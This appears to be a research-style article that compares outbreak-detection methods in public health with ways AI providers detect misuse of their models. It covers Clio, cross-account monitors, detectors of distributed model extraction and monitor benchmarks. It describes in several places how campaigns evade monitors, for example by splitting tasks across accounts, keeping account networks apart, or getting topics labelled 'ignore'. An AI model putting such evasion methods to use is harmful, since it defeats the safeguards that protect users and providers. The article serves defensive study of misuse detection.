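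The condition is hard to meet because the tree must group together the clusters that the campaign uses, and whoever built the tree had ordinary users in mind. A fraud that needs translated text, a payment page and a list of phone numbers would fall under three categories. The tree also has to stay the same for the whole period, so a provider would have to keep one hierarchy instead of taking a new one from each Clio run.

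A frozen tree has the opposite problem: it can go out of date. In October 2022, New York's scan was late to flag a group of coronavirus variants that had been in the city for more than a month. The software that assigned samples to branches had filed these variants under an older name, and the signal appeared as soon as an update moved them.

### Scanning linked accounts

Circles fit badly when an outbreak follows a river or a railway line. Graph-based scans use a network instead. Each node is a place, and a line joins two nodes if a disease might spread between them. The scan looks for connected sets of nodes with more cases than expected. Costa and Kulldorff (2014), in *Maximum linkage space-time permutation scan statistics for disease outbreak detection*, built such a network for influenza in New England from adjoining areas, main roads and nearest neighbours.

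In model traffic, the nodes would be accounts or small groups of accounts, and lines would join those that share payment cards, network addresses or timing. A graph scan assumes that a campaign's accounts are all connected through these lines. If an operator keeps two halves of a network strictly apart, the scan treats them as two smaller campaigns, and either may be too weak to raise an alert.

Flexible windows also have a drawback, because they can join whichever areas happen to have high counts. Levin-Rector and colleagues warn of "spindly, octopus-like clusters" joined by long, thin connections. Takahashi and colleagues measured the trade-off with simulated outbreaks in New York. The table shows the share of severe outbreaks that each method detected on the first day, with windows of up to 20 postcodes.

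| Simulated outbreak | Circular windows | Flexible windows |
|---|---|---|
| One postcode in Brooklyn | 86% | 76% |
| Twenty postcodes along the Hudson River | 60% | 66% |

By the third day, both methods detected more than 99% of these outbreaks. In Costa and Kulldorff's simulations, one irregular version found about as many outbreaks as cylinders did, but both irregular versions gave more false signals. So a network is worth using when its lines follow the spread, and otherwise a simple shape may do as well.

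Computing time limits how large a network can be searched. GraphScan, which is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring connected set, takes about six times as long for every ten nodes added and becomes impractical beyond 200 to 300 nodes. Some distillation campaigns used thousands of accounts, so a provider would have to group accounts before searching or accept an approximate search.

The provider also has no correct network to start from. Somanchi and Neill (2017), in *Graph Structure Learning from Unlabeled Data for Event Detection*, developed a way to learn the lines between nodes from past outbreaks. Their method starts with every pair of nodes joined and removes the lines that matter least to the scores. The learned networks made detection faster and more accurate on simulated outbreaks added to hospital data from Pittsburgh's county. But most of those experiments used 200 training outbreaks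 that spread over one fixed network. A provider has fewer known campaigns to learn from, and an operator who loses a batch of accounts can link the next batch differently.

### Scanning any combination

A subset scan does not require the clusters it combines to be neighbours. Five thousand clusters have $2^{5000}$ possible combinations, far too many to test. *Statistically-Robust Clustering Techniques for Mapping Spatial Hotspots* (2021) explains that, for many scoring formulas, the best combination always consists of the top few clusters when they are ranked by a suitable measure. For counts like these, the measure is the ratio of observed to expected. The last column of this invented example scores each cluster together with all those above it, using the simplified formula.

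| Cluster | Observed | Expected | Ratio | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 1.50 | 2.16 |
| B | 14 | 10 | 1.40 | 2.85 |
| C | 24 | 20 | 1.20 | **2.91** |
| D | 21 | 21 | 1.00 | 2.11 |
| E | 15 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The program finds the best combination, A, B and C, with five calculations instead of 31. With 5,000 clusters, it needs 5,000 calculations. The scan seems able to detect the fraud that spans three categories, because it can combine clusters that have nothing visible in common.

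However, it can also combine chance rises that have nothing in common. Suppose 5,000 clusters each average 21 conversations a day, with ordinary Poisson variation and no campaign. The highest-scoring combination would include about 1,400 clusters that happened to have a busy day, and it would score nearly 1,000. Shuffling would correctly prevent a false alert, but the scan would miss a campaign that added four conversations to each of 50 clusters, because that campaign scores only 18 on its own. Somanchi and Neill note the same problem in networks with too many lines, which produce high scores even when nothing is happening.

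Subset scans therefore need some limit on what they may combine. They can allow only items near each other, or keep only the connected part of the result, as *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022) does when it compares a subset scan with methods that use a network. *Semantic Scan* (2016) applies the approach to free text, looking for new topics concentrated in one place. If account links or similar wording narrowed the 5,000 clusters to 200 that included the campaign's 50, chance alone would produce a top score of only about 40, and the extra 200 conversations could stand out.

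## How can surveillance find a kind of misuse that nobody has defined?

Counting conversations requires categories, and a new kind of misuse doesn't have one yet. Health departments have the same difficulty with new illnesses. In March 2018, more than 90 people in five US states went to emergency departments with unexplained bleeding, and investigators traced it to synthetic marijuana laced with rat poison. These patients didn't obviously fit any category in a list of syndromes such as respiratory and gastrointestinal illness.

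*Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways an outbreak can go unnoticed when software sorts its cases into existing categories. Suppose 12 people with a new illness arrive on the same day. If the software files them all under a syndrome that averages 400 visits a day, with Poisson variation, they raise its count by only 0.6 standard deviations. If it splits them evenly among four syndromes, each gets three extra visits. The 12 visits would be unmistakable in a category of their own, which would normally be empty.

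Both problems appeared in the earlier examples from model traffic. The parcel-fee messages were diluted in a large cluster of delivery notices, and the fraud that needed translations, a payment page and phone numbers was split among three categories.

A health department can start tracking a new syndrome once someone notices the need. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in October 2012, epidemiologists reading complaints by hand saw more mentions of methadone, dialysis and oxygen. Outpatient clinics had closed, so their patients were going to hospital instead. The epidemiologists created a "needs medication" syndrome to count these patients.

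Presyndromic surveillance automatically learns new categories from the latest text, instead of sorting complaints into a fixed list. Early versions compared how often each word appeared in recent and past complaints. They kept flagging typing errors and unusual abbreviations, and they couldn't detect a new combination of ordinary words.

### How MUSES creates categories

Nobles and colleagues built the MUSES (multidimensional semantic scan) system with New York's health department. It uses topic modelling, which finds words that tend to occur together. A topic is a list of words, each with a probability. The words "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhoea" might have high probabilities in one topic, and "cough" and "breath" in another.

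The algorithm starts by assigning every word in every complaint to a topic at random. It then goes through the words again and again, reassigning each one. The probability that word $w$ in complaint $d$ goes to topic $k$ is

$$P(k) \propto \phi_k(w)\,\theta_d(k)$$

where $\phi_k(w)$ is roughly the share of topic $k$'s words that are $w$, and $\theta_d(k)$ is roughly the share of the complaint's words that belong to topic $k$. After many passes, words that often appear in the same complaints end up in the same topic.

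MUSES learns 25 topics from past complaints and freezes them. It then learns 25 more from the last three hours of complaints, in which any word can still be assigned to a frozen topic. Words that fit the old topics well are assigned to those, so the new topics form from the remaining words. MUSES once found nine patients who had drunk tainted coffee. A symptom such as vomiting would fit an old topic, but "coffee" would not, and a few people mentioning it within hours of one another can be enough to form a new topic.

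The system assigns each complaint to its most probable topic, then checks each new topic for unusually many complaints. It searches periods of one to three hours, at one hospital or all of them, in any run of neighbouring age groups, and in one sex or both. Like other scan statistics, it corrects for the number of combinations searched.

The topics in MUSES change every hour, so it calculates a baseline for each new topic by counting the matching complaints from the previous 28 days. A provider whose usage clusters change with every run could do the same with stored conversations.

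### Two blinded tests

Nobles and colleagues ran MUSES and a keyword method on more than 28 million visits to 53 New York hospitals between 2010 and 2016. They took the 500 highest-scoring clusters from each method and shuffled them together. Health department staff then judged the clusters without knowing which method had found each one. A cluster was "meaningful" if the cases belonged together, and "highly relevant" if it might be worth investigating. For example, a group of car accident victims was meaningful but not highly relevant.

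| | MUSES | Keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful clusters among the top 500 | 320 | 246 |
| Clusters staff must read to find 100 meaningful ones | 159 | 225 |
| Highly relevant clusters among the top 200 | 26 | 17 |

The difference between meaningful and highly relevant clusters is larger than the difference between the two methods. Of MUSES's top 200 clusters, 128 were meaningful, but only 26 were highly relevant, meaning worth a closer look. Another 28 were about car accidents, 12 were about medical evaluations or clearances, and 8 were about drunkenness. The positive predictive value was therefore 64% for meaningful clusters and 13% for highly relevant ones, and a team with limited time cares about the 13%.

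This test also gave MUSES information that a live system wouldn't have. Its "past" topics came from a sample of visits across all six years, including visits made after the date of each simulated analysis.

The second test avoided this by learning the old topics from 2015 data and running on data from January to September 2016. It compared the original system with a version that learned from feedback. Every day, staff labelled each version's top five clusters as something to monitor, something to ignore, or meaningless. Every two weeks, the feedback version added the labelled topics to its frozen set. It kept scanning the topics marked "monitor" and stopped scanning the ones marked "ignore".

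| Over 38 weeks | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant clusters | 32 | 49 |
| Different types of relevant event | 18 | 24 |
| Repeats of topics marked "monitor" | 8 | 18 |
| Repeats of topics marked "ignore" | 78 | 3 |

Feedback clearly saved staff from reading about the same car accidents repeatedly, but it less clearly helped them find new things. Of the 49 relevant clusters found with feedback, 18 came from topics that staff had already asked to monitor and 31 from newly learned topics. The version without feedback found 32, about the same as those 31. But the 31 were more varied and included rare events such as a family exposed to lead paint.

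Even with feedback, fewer than 4% of the 1,330 clusters (five a day for 38 weeks) were highly relevant. This low rate may be acceptable when staff need only a few minutes a day to look through the clusters, as Nobles and colleagues estimate. Investigating linked model accounts would take much longer.

There is little other evidence to compare with these results. Gomes Ferreira, Anžel and colleagues (2026), in *Advocating the potential of artificial intelligence for syndrome discovery*, found 15 studies that used AI to define syndromes from clinical data. Only two, including the MUSES study, looked for syndromes that nobody had seen before.

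### Could feedback hide a new threat?

MUSES cannot scan a topic that staff have told it to ignore, so it can miss a new threat that resembles an old nuisance. Suppose an analyst at an AI provider marks courier firms' messages as "ignore". The topic gives "parcel" and "delivery" a probability of 0.3 each, and "text" and "reschedule" 0.2 each. A fraud then begins with the same words and probabilities, except that "fee" replaces "reschedule". Because three of the fraud's four words match the ignored topic, MUSES would probably assign the fraudulent messages to it.

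Nobles and colleagues measure the similarity of two topics by taking the smaller of each word's two probabilities and adding these up. For the fraud and the courier messages, that gives 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.8. They matched a cluster to an earlier topic if the similarity was above 0.6.

The feedback experiment provides only weak evidence of how often this happens. The version without feedback found three types of relevant event that the version with feedback missed: a chemical exposure, a need for dialysis and requests for medication refills. Nobles and colleagues don't say whether "ignore" labels caused the misses. They also didn't plant a new outbreak that resembled an ignored topic, which would have tested the risk directly.

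They did run a related test on the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using complaints from March to June 2020. Most COVID symptoms also occur in flu or colds, so they expected many cases to fall under old topics and had MUSES scan those too. This made almost no difference, as 32 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters came from new topics. Once enough people arrived with coughs and fevers, MUSES had formed new topics focused narrowly on those symptoms.

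A surge can therefore separate from an old category, but it may have to become large first. New York confirmed its first COVID case on 1 March, and the earliest of the 33 clusters that were probably or possibly COVID date from 17 and 18 March. Martinez, Rozova and colleagues (2026) credit MUSES with identifying COVID clusters "at early stages" in *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing*, but those dates don't support this. A misuse campaign of a few hundred conversations might never be large enough to form its own topic.

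Nobles and colleagues suggest running presyndromic surveillance alongside ordinary counts of known syndromes, which would catch a rise in a familiar category. A provider could also keep counting the clusters it ignores and raise an alert if one doubled. It could also apply the "ignore" label only when both the words and the account match. If an analyst has checked 40 courier firms, the scan would skip their messages but still include the same words from 200 new accounts. This would also make it harder for an operator to hide a fraud by first sending harmless requests until staff marked the topic "ignore".

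### Looking for what known categories can't explain

Another approach is to model the known diseases well and look for patients who don't fit any of them. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* (Aronis, Ye and colleagues, 2024) does this with records from five emergency departments around Pittsburgh. Its system, ILI Tracker, models influenza and three other respiratory infections, plus a category for everything else. Each day it estimates how common each disease is, then calculates how probable the day's patients would be if these were the only diseases around. It flags the day as unusual if that probability is lower than on almost all of the previous 60 days.

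On data from 2014, ILI Tracker flagged 25 August and then four days in the week from 2 September. Most of the patients who fitted its disease models worst had respiratory symptoms. The pattern matched enterovirus D68, which was then spreading among American children. ILI Tracker had no model for that virus. A standard forecasting method run on the same data detected the outbreak 14 days later.

A single flag means little, because chance alone would produce about six a year. With a threshold of 1% and 60 days for comparison, the system flags a day only if it is less probable than all 60, which would happen about once every 61 days if the days differed only by chance. Five flags in about two weeks are much harder to attribute to chance. The system also flagged a day in November that Aronis and colleagues could not explain.

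ILI Tracker can list the patients who fit worst, so doctors know whom to test, which they couldn't learn from a raised count. A provider could similarly list the conversations furthest from every established usage cluster. But this would find only requests that are unusual in themselves. It would have missed the search-engine spammers, whose keyword requests would have been close to the centre of an ordinary cluster.

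### Clio during a launch and an election

Anthropic has used Clio to look for unexpected misuse at least twice. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. The company had tested for risks beforehand but assumed it had not thought of everything. It ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was using a computer. Tamkin and colleagues report that staff used the results to refine safety measures, understand the harms better and act against accounts. They don't name any harm that Clio revealed for the first time, or say how soon after the launch any such harm appeared.

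*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a second tool that Anthropic used at the same launch. A model summarised each interaction and then summarised hundreds of those summaries together, usually for one user at a time. This can expose a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, even though any one click might be a legitimate test of a website. The model had a written list of harms, but it was also instructed to flag clearly harmful behaviour that the list left out. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover.

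Those attempts presumably came from Anthropic's own testers, since Sumers and colleagues report seeing nothing worse from anyone else than a small amount of advertising spam. The result shows that a model can fill gaps in a list of harms. However, the danger of explosives is well known, and any capable model was trained on text about it. A method of misuse that nobody has written about would be a harder test.

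*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) used a language model to sort illicit online promotions into a list of known categories, and let it propose a new category when none fitted. A second prompt had the model merge proposals that meant the same thing. This produced eight categories that were missing from the list, including usury, illegal immigration and software piracy. These three are old offences, so they were omissions from the list rather than new kinds of crime. The method is still useful to a provider as an inexpensive way to find out what its classifiers don't cover.

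Anthropic also used Clio during the 2024 US election, when most of the activity the company removed was campaigning that its rules already banned. If a cluster looked suspicious, staff sometimes ran Clio on it again or read some of the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of overall use for the year, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. Roughly two-thirds of the election conversations in the week of the vote asked Claude to explain or analyse politics. Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, some of which were only warnings.

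Election traffic more than doubled, mainly because people wanted to understand the election. A system that compared the count with its baseline would have raised an alert, and investigators would have found voters and students. Anthropic's staff avoided this false alarm by reading what was in the clusters instead of relying on the rise in traffic. But they knew the date of the election and which topic to look at, and investigators wouldn't know either in advance for an unknown misuse campaign.

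Misuse can also turn up when nobody is looking for it. In the 2026 pilot, outside researchers studied Claude conversations to learn about matters like productivity and how people feel when they use AI. Some of their categories revealed violations of Anthropic's rules, such as people seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. Anthropic (2026) says it routinely passes such findings to its safety staff in aggregated form. Studying the same traffic with many different questions may therefore be a reasonable way to look for unknown misuse, since each question sorts the conversations differently.

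### New does not mean harmful

Unlike outbreaks of a new disease, which are always harmful, most new uses of a model are welcome, and there may be hundreds of them after a launch. A system that looks only for novelty would therefore mostly report welcome uses.

Novelty is a weak guide even in medicine. In *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care*, Homburg, Danoe and colleagues (2025) built a system called ERNIE that groups unusual notes written by family doctors. It found no clusters in July 2022, a month with no known outbreak. When they added 30 invented cases of West Nile virus to real notes from February 2020, ERNIE put 27 of them into one cluster with only six other patients.

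ERNIE also found 32 clusters in notes from January and February 2020, mostly from before the first confirmed Dutch case of COVID-19 on 27 February. One contained eight consultations that mentioned a metallic taste, cough and headache. In hindsight this looks like COVID, but at the time a health department would have had 31 other clusters to consider and no reason to pick that one. By March the right cluster was obvious because it had 498 consultations.

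A provider could narrow down which new clusters to investigate by rating each one for harm, as Clio's concern scores do. Suppose a launch produces 505 new clusters, five of them from misuse campaigns. If the rating flags four of the five and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, staff have 54 clusters to investigate instead of 505, and about 7% of them come from misuse campaigns, compared with 1% before. However, the campaign that the rating misses is likely to be one whose requests look innocent.

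The timing of a new cluster can also help explain it. For one study in the 2026 pilot, Anthropic sampled coding conversations from before and after the release of a new model so that researchers could compare them. A safety team could use the same design to see which new clusters depend on a new feature. Clusters that appear when nothing has been released need some other explanation, such as a news event, a popular online tutorial or a campaign. The method fails when a campaign moves to the new model as soon as it comes out, as MiniMax's did.

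Investigators often can't tell a cluster's purpose from its text and timing, but they can learn more by finding out who is behind it. If 300 unconnected people start asking for the same unusual thing, they may have seen the same video. An innocent explanation is much less likely if the 300 accounts were all opened in one week and share a few payment cards.

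## Can comparing accounts catch a campaign while each request looks harmless?

Anthropic's staff found the search-engine spammers by examining clusters of past conversations, after the spammers already had their keywords. A monitor that compared accounts as requests arrived could refuse some of those requests during a campaign. In May 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University tested such a monitor on simulated traffic in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

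In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found promise in defences that track one user's requests over time. But such defences can't follow harmful work spread over several accounts.

### How the detector works

An ordinary single-conversation monitor first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on the request and the conversation so far. The detector then computes an embedding of the conversation and finds the existing cluster whose centre is most similar to it:

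$$j^* = \arg\max_{j}\,\langle e, c_j \rangle$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of the conversation and $c_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is larger the more closely two embeddings point in the same direction. If the best match falls below a threshold, the conversation starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the best-matching cluster and shifts that cluster's centre slightly.

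This method is called online clustering, because the clusters grow as traffic arrives. Clio's way of dividing up a whole sample at once would be too slow for live requests. Suppose a provider has 100,000 stored conversations in 2,000 clusters. Comparing every pair of conversations would take about five billion comparisons, but placing a new conversation takes only 2,000. The clusters also carry over from one day to the next, so a group like the parcel-fee messages is less likely to change clusters overnight. They can still change, because their centres drift and the detector merges clusters that keep matching the same conversations.

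The detector keeps a list of each cluster's most suspicious conversations, without duplicates. It adds up the highest few scores and sends the cluster for review if their total passes one threshold and enough of them pass a lower one. Suppose a provider refuses any single request that scores above 0.8, and reviews a cluster when its five highest scores add up to at least 2. Five accounts send related requests that score 0.45, 0.42, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38. All five are well below 0.8, but they total 2.05, so the cluster goes to review. A single request also triggers a review if it scores high but not high enough to be refused.

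In the review, a language model reads the strongest conversations together, each labelled with its session, and decides whether to refuse the current request. It is instructed to treat similar offensive steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, and not to refuse just because someone mentions a software vulnerability.

Few requests reach this stage, so about 99% of all requests take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor. Passing on only the strongest evidence may also help the reviewing model. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, gave one model a complete log of many sessions and asked it to find attacks. It detected only about half as many when the evidence was visible only across sessions, even though the log fitted easily in its context window. Recall held up when the model saw only the 50 most suspicious fragments. The benchmark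 is small, with 54 scenarios in each set, and the tests covered models from a single family.

### Results on simulated traffic

The Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon researchers mixed conversations from 50 attack tasks in cybersecurity exercises with harmless ones from coding and web-browsing tasks, using 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At the higher ratio, for example, 272 harmful conversations would be mixed with 27,200 harmless ones. They ran the test five times, each with a new sample of harmless conversations. The ordinary and cross-account monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, so a stronger model doesn't explain the difference between them.

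A campaign counted as detected if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaign recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
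| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |

When both monitors have a 1.47% false positive rate, the one that compares accounts catches about five more campaigns out of 50. At 85% recall, the ordinary monitor would interrupt about 2,450 of 27,200 harmless conversations, and the cross-account monitor about 1,170. The five repetitions changed the harmless conversations but used the same 50 tasks, so they show little about how well the detector would do against other kinds of attack.

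The researchers also say that their monitor detects attacks about 30% earlier. They measured delay as the number of attacker turns before the first refusal, and counted a missed campaign as detected at its end. At 100 to one, their measure TTD99 was 25.4 turns for the cross-account monitor, which had 85.0% recall, and 37.2 turns for an ordinary monitor, which had 68.3% recall. If TTD99 is the 99th percentile, as the name suggests, it probably falls among the missed campaigns, because both monitors missed far more than 1%. Some of the apparent gain in speed would then reflect which campaigns each monitor missed.

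According to the researchers, the advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic is very large. The table doesn't clearly show this, since the cross-account monitor leads by 6 to 12 percentage points at ten to one and by 11 at 100 to one. But there is good reason to expect it. Suppose 1% of the harmless conversations in a cluster are legitimate security work that scores 0.4 or more. A cluster with 100 harmless conversations has about one of these, and a cluster with 1,000 has about ten, so the larger cluster's five highest scores add up to at least 2 without any campaign. The provider then has to raise the threshold, and the five accounts with a total of 2.05 may no longer reach it.

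### How harmless did the requests look?

The ordinary monitor's results show that many of the attack conversations looked at least a little suspicious. The 50 campaigns contained 272 harmful conversations, or about five each. If the monitor had flagged these only as often as harmless conversations, 1.47% of the time, it would have caught fewer than 10% of the campaigns, but it caught 55%.

The cross-account monitor also depends on individual requests looking slightly suspicious. The search-engine spammers' keyword requests might have scored 0.02 each. The detector in the example adds up only the five highest scores, so a thousand such requests would total 0.1, the same as five. It would probably have missed this network, which Clio found without using suspicion scores.

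Results were similar when six testers spent two months trying to get past the monitor, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. The monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules, because the testers reused variations of the same prompt in different sessions. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. Comparing accounts therefore helps when people repeat something that is already slightly suspicious. The testers also found that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false positives, so the researchers changed how the detector stores and ranks evidence.

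### What the false positive rate would mean in practice

Harmful conversations are probably much rarer in real traffic than in the test. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 66% of harmful conversations and 1.47% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 66 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 14,700 of the rest. The share of flags that are correct is

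$$\frac{66}{66 + 14{,}700} \approx 0.4\%$$

or about one in 220. The next table applies the same two rates to other mixes of traffic.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |

If harmless cases outnumbered harmful ones 10,000 to one, half the flags would be correct only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.0066%, less than 1/200 of the rate in the test.

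Even 0.4% is probably too high, because it assumes the monitor flags 66% of harmful conversations, while the study's 65.8% recall is for whole campaigns. If each campaign had five conversations and the monitor had an independent chance of catching each one, it would need to flag only about 19% of harmful conversations to catch 66% of campaigns. Only about 0.1% of its flags would then be correct.

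However, the false positive rate might be much lower across everything people ask a chatbot, because the harmless conversations in the test came mostly from agents doing technical work, which is easier to confuse with hacking than a recipe request is. Staff could also investigate clusters of conversations instead of individual ones, and 14,700 flags might belong to only a few hundred clusters. But each flag in this test is a refused request, so grouping them afterwards would save staff time without helping the users who were refused.

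*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower false positive rate. Its system compares each request with earlier ones and uses no account data. On synthetic traffic, it blocked at least one request for more than 76% of harmful aims and wrongly blocked under 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, it first blocked an attacker between the second and third request on average, so the attacker would usually have received one or two answers by then. If the 76% applied to each request and one request in 10,000 were harmful, about 4% of blocks would be correct.

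A later paper, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports less encouraging results. When the provider couldn't link the accounts, none of the ten policies tested stopped attacks while keeping wrongly blocked requests within set limits.

### Campaigns without suspicious requests

A monitor can also look for accounts that are unusually alike, regardless of how suspicious each one looks. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested this approach against illicit distillation, using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and treating each network address as an account. In the simplest campaigns, 50 accounts sent ordinary maths problems, each at the pace of a typical user, so no single request or account would have looked suspicious.

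The best of Khilar's detectors summarises the topics each account asked about in a week and subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks. It then looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal in the same direction. It ignores how far each account differs, because otherwise one user with a single obsession could dominate the result. It then scores the group and compares the score with those of the most distinctive groups in past weeks. Khilar used whole past weeks because shuffling accounts or requests, as scan statistics shuffle dates, would break up the harmless groups that the detector should not flag.

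Khilar developed the detectors on earlier data, then ran them once on 17 later weeks without changing them further. Three detectors caught the maths campaigns in 86–100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign. In the earlier data, monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1%. This is the clearest evidence that comparing accounts can reveal a campaign made up entirely of innocent requests. A false alarm in 2% of weeks is about one a year, which is much more tolerable than thousands of wrong refusals.

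However, harmless users coordinate too. Students with the same homework ask about the same problems, and a company may send templated prompts from several accounts. Khilar argues that a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group that week. For instance, a customer who ran a standard maths test on the model from ten accounts would have set off the best detector every week. One measure of harmless coordination roughly doubled between the earlier and later data, so a provider would have to keep measuring it on its own traffic.

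Real coordination can also raise the false alarm rate of a method that works well in simpler tests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a statistical test that compares a window of mixed traffic with trusted harmless traffic. It produced almost no false alarms in the original experiments. Khilar ran a test of this type on WildChat with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, but it gave them in 11.6%. The harmless conversations in the Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon test came from separate public datasets, so they probably contained little of this coordination either.

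Scale is a more serious problem. The 50 campaign accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts in Khilar's main tests, but they would be only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. When the share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate. The campaign accounts still produced a signal, but the detector picked the wrong group. A provider could try running the detector on smaller populations, such as new accounts that use one product, but the campaign would need to be concentrated in the population it chose.

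### From a few known accounts to the rest

Comparing accounts works better when the provider already suspects some of them. In tests on earlier data, one of Khilar's detectors flagged groups in which 94–100% of accounts belonged to the campaign, but it found only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts, leaving the provider to find the rest. Starting from 30% of the accounts, a search for others with similar topics recovered 96–100% of the campaign, although Khilar gave the search the number of accounts and chose the threshold knowing which accounts belonged to the campaign.

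Timing can link accounts without using the text at all. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses only the times at which each request arrives and its answer ends. When one program shares its work among many accounts, the accounts take turns. A simple measure of this is

$$R = \frac{\text{variance of the total number of requests in progress}}{\text{sum of the variances for each account}}$$

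Suppose 40 unconnected people each use a model a fifth of the time. On average, eight are using it at any moment, but that number varies with a standard deviation of about 2.5, and $R$ is close to 1. If eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy starts a new request as soon as its last answer ends, the number of accounts in use stays near eight and $R$ is close to 0.

Given a fifth of a group's accounts, the timing method ranked the rest within 20 minutes. In tests with several ways of dividing work among accounts, a random account from the group ranked above a random unrelated one 92–100% of the time. Some of these tests used logs of up to 3,069 real accounts from a working AI service. At 92%, the average account from the group would rank below about 8% of unrelated accounts, or roughly 240 out of 3,000, so staff couldn't simply ban every account near the top.

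Khilar's search for hidden groups in the real logs failed when it had no known accounts to start from. The method also links the accounts of a legitimate company that spreads its jobs over several accounts just as well, because shared timing reveals shared software but not its purpose. The method is therefore most useful after another monitor or an investigator has found good reason to suspect a few accounts.

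### Does the flag come at the right moment?

A monitor can detect a campaign but flag it too early or too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents. In each harmful transcript, they marked a "harm window" that runs from when the agent first commits to a harmful action until it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and passes on the stolen data at message 68, so a flag at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

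The researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which is far too many for a service where misuse is rare. When a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, most monitors flagged 78–96% of the harmful transcripts. But the monitors that judged the agent's actions placed their first flag inside the window in only 33–50% of harmful transcripts. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. For one of the models, choosing the thresholds on separate data lowered the share by about 12 percentage points on average.

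Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A monitor that flags this early may be reacting to something that many harmless users also do. Pramod and colleagues tested this with matching transcripts in which the agent refuses the first harmful step. Most models still flagged 28–48% of these, although the agent never did anything harmful.

The benchmark tests only single conversations, so it doesn't show whether a cross-account monitor has the same problem. The delay measure in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* wouldn't reveal that problem, because it counts a refusal on the attacker's first turn as a perfect delay of zero. Timing is also harder to judge across accounts. If five people each ask for a harmless piece of a task, somebody has to decide which request turns them into a campaign, and a refusal before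 that point could just as easily stop a student as an attacker.

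## How well does syndromic surveillance detect outbreaks?

Health departments have run outbreak detection on live data for more than 20 years, and researchers have tested it many times. It detects large, sudden outbreaks well and small local ones badly. Measured performance also depends on how the test is designed, so an AI provider would have to choose its test carefully.

### Ways of testing a system

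Researchers can test outbreak detection by replaying past outbreaks, adding simulated outbreaks to real data, or following up live alerts. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 63 evaluations. Of these, 73% used only real outbreaks, 17% only synthetic ones, and 10% both.

In a replay, the system works through old data as if each day were the present. *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections* (van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues, 2010) replayed 290,762 Dutch hospital admissions, with two large outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease as positive controls, meaning known outbreaks that a working system should find. The outbreaks in a replay are real, but there are usually few of them, and researchers know about them only because somebody noticed them at the time. An outbreak that only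 the system detects therefore counts as a false alarm.

Evaluators also have to decide which alerts match which outbreaks. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* counted a warning as a match if it came during an outbreak or within four weeks of one. A wider window would have counted more of the system's warnings as matches.

With simulated outbreaks, researchers know exactly when each one began and how many cases it added. Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, added 310 simulated outbreaks to real daily counts from Seattle and compared six algorithms at the same alert rate. However, simulated outbreaks may look different from real ones, and alerts for unknown real outbreaks in the background data count as false alarms.

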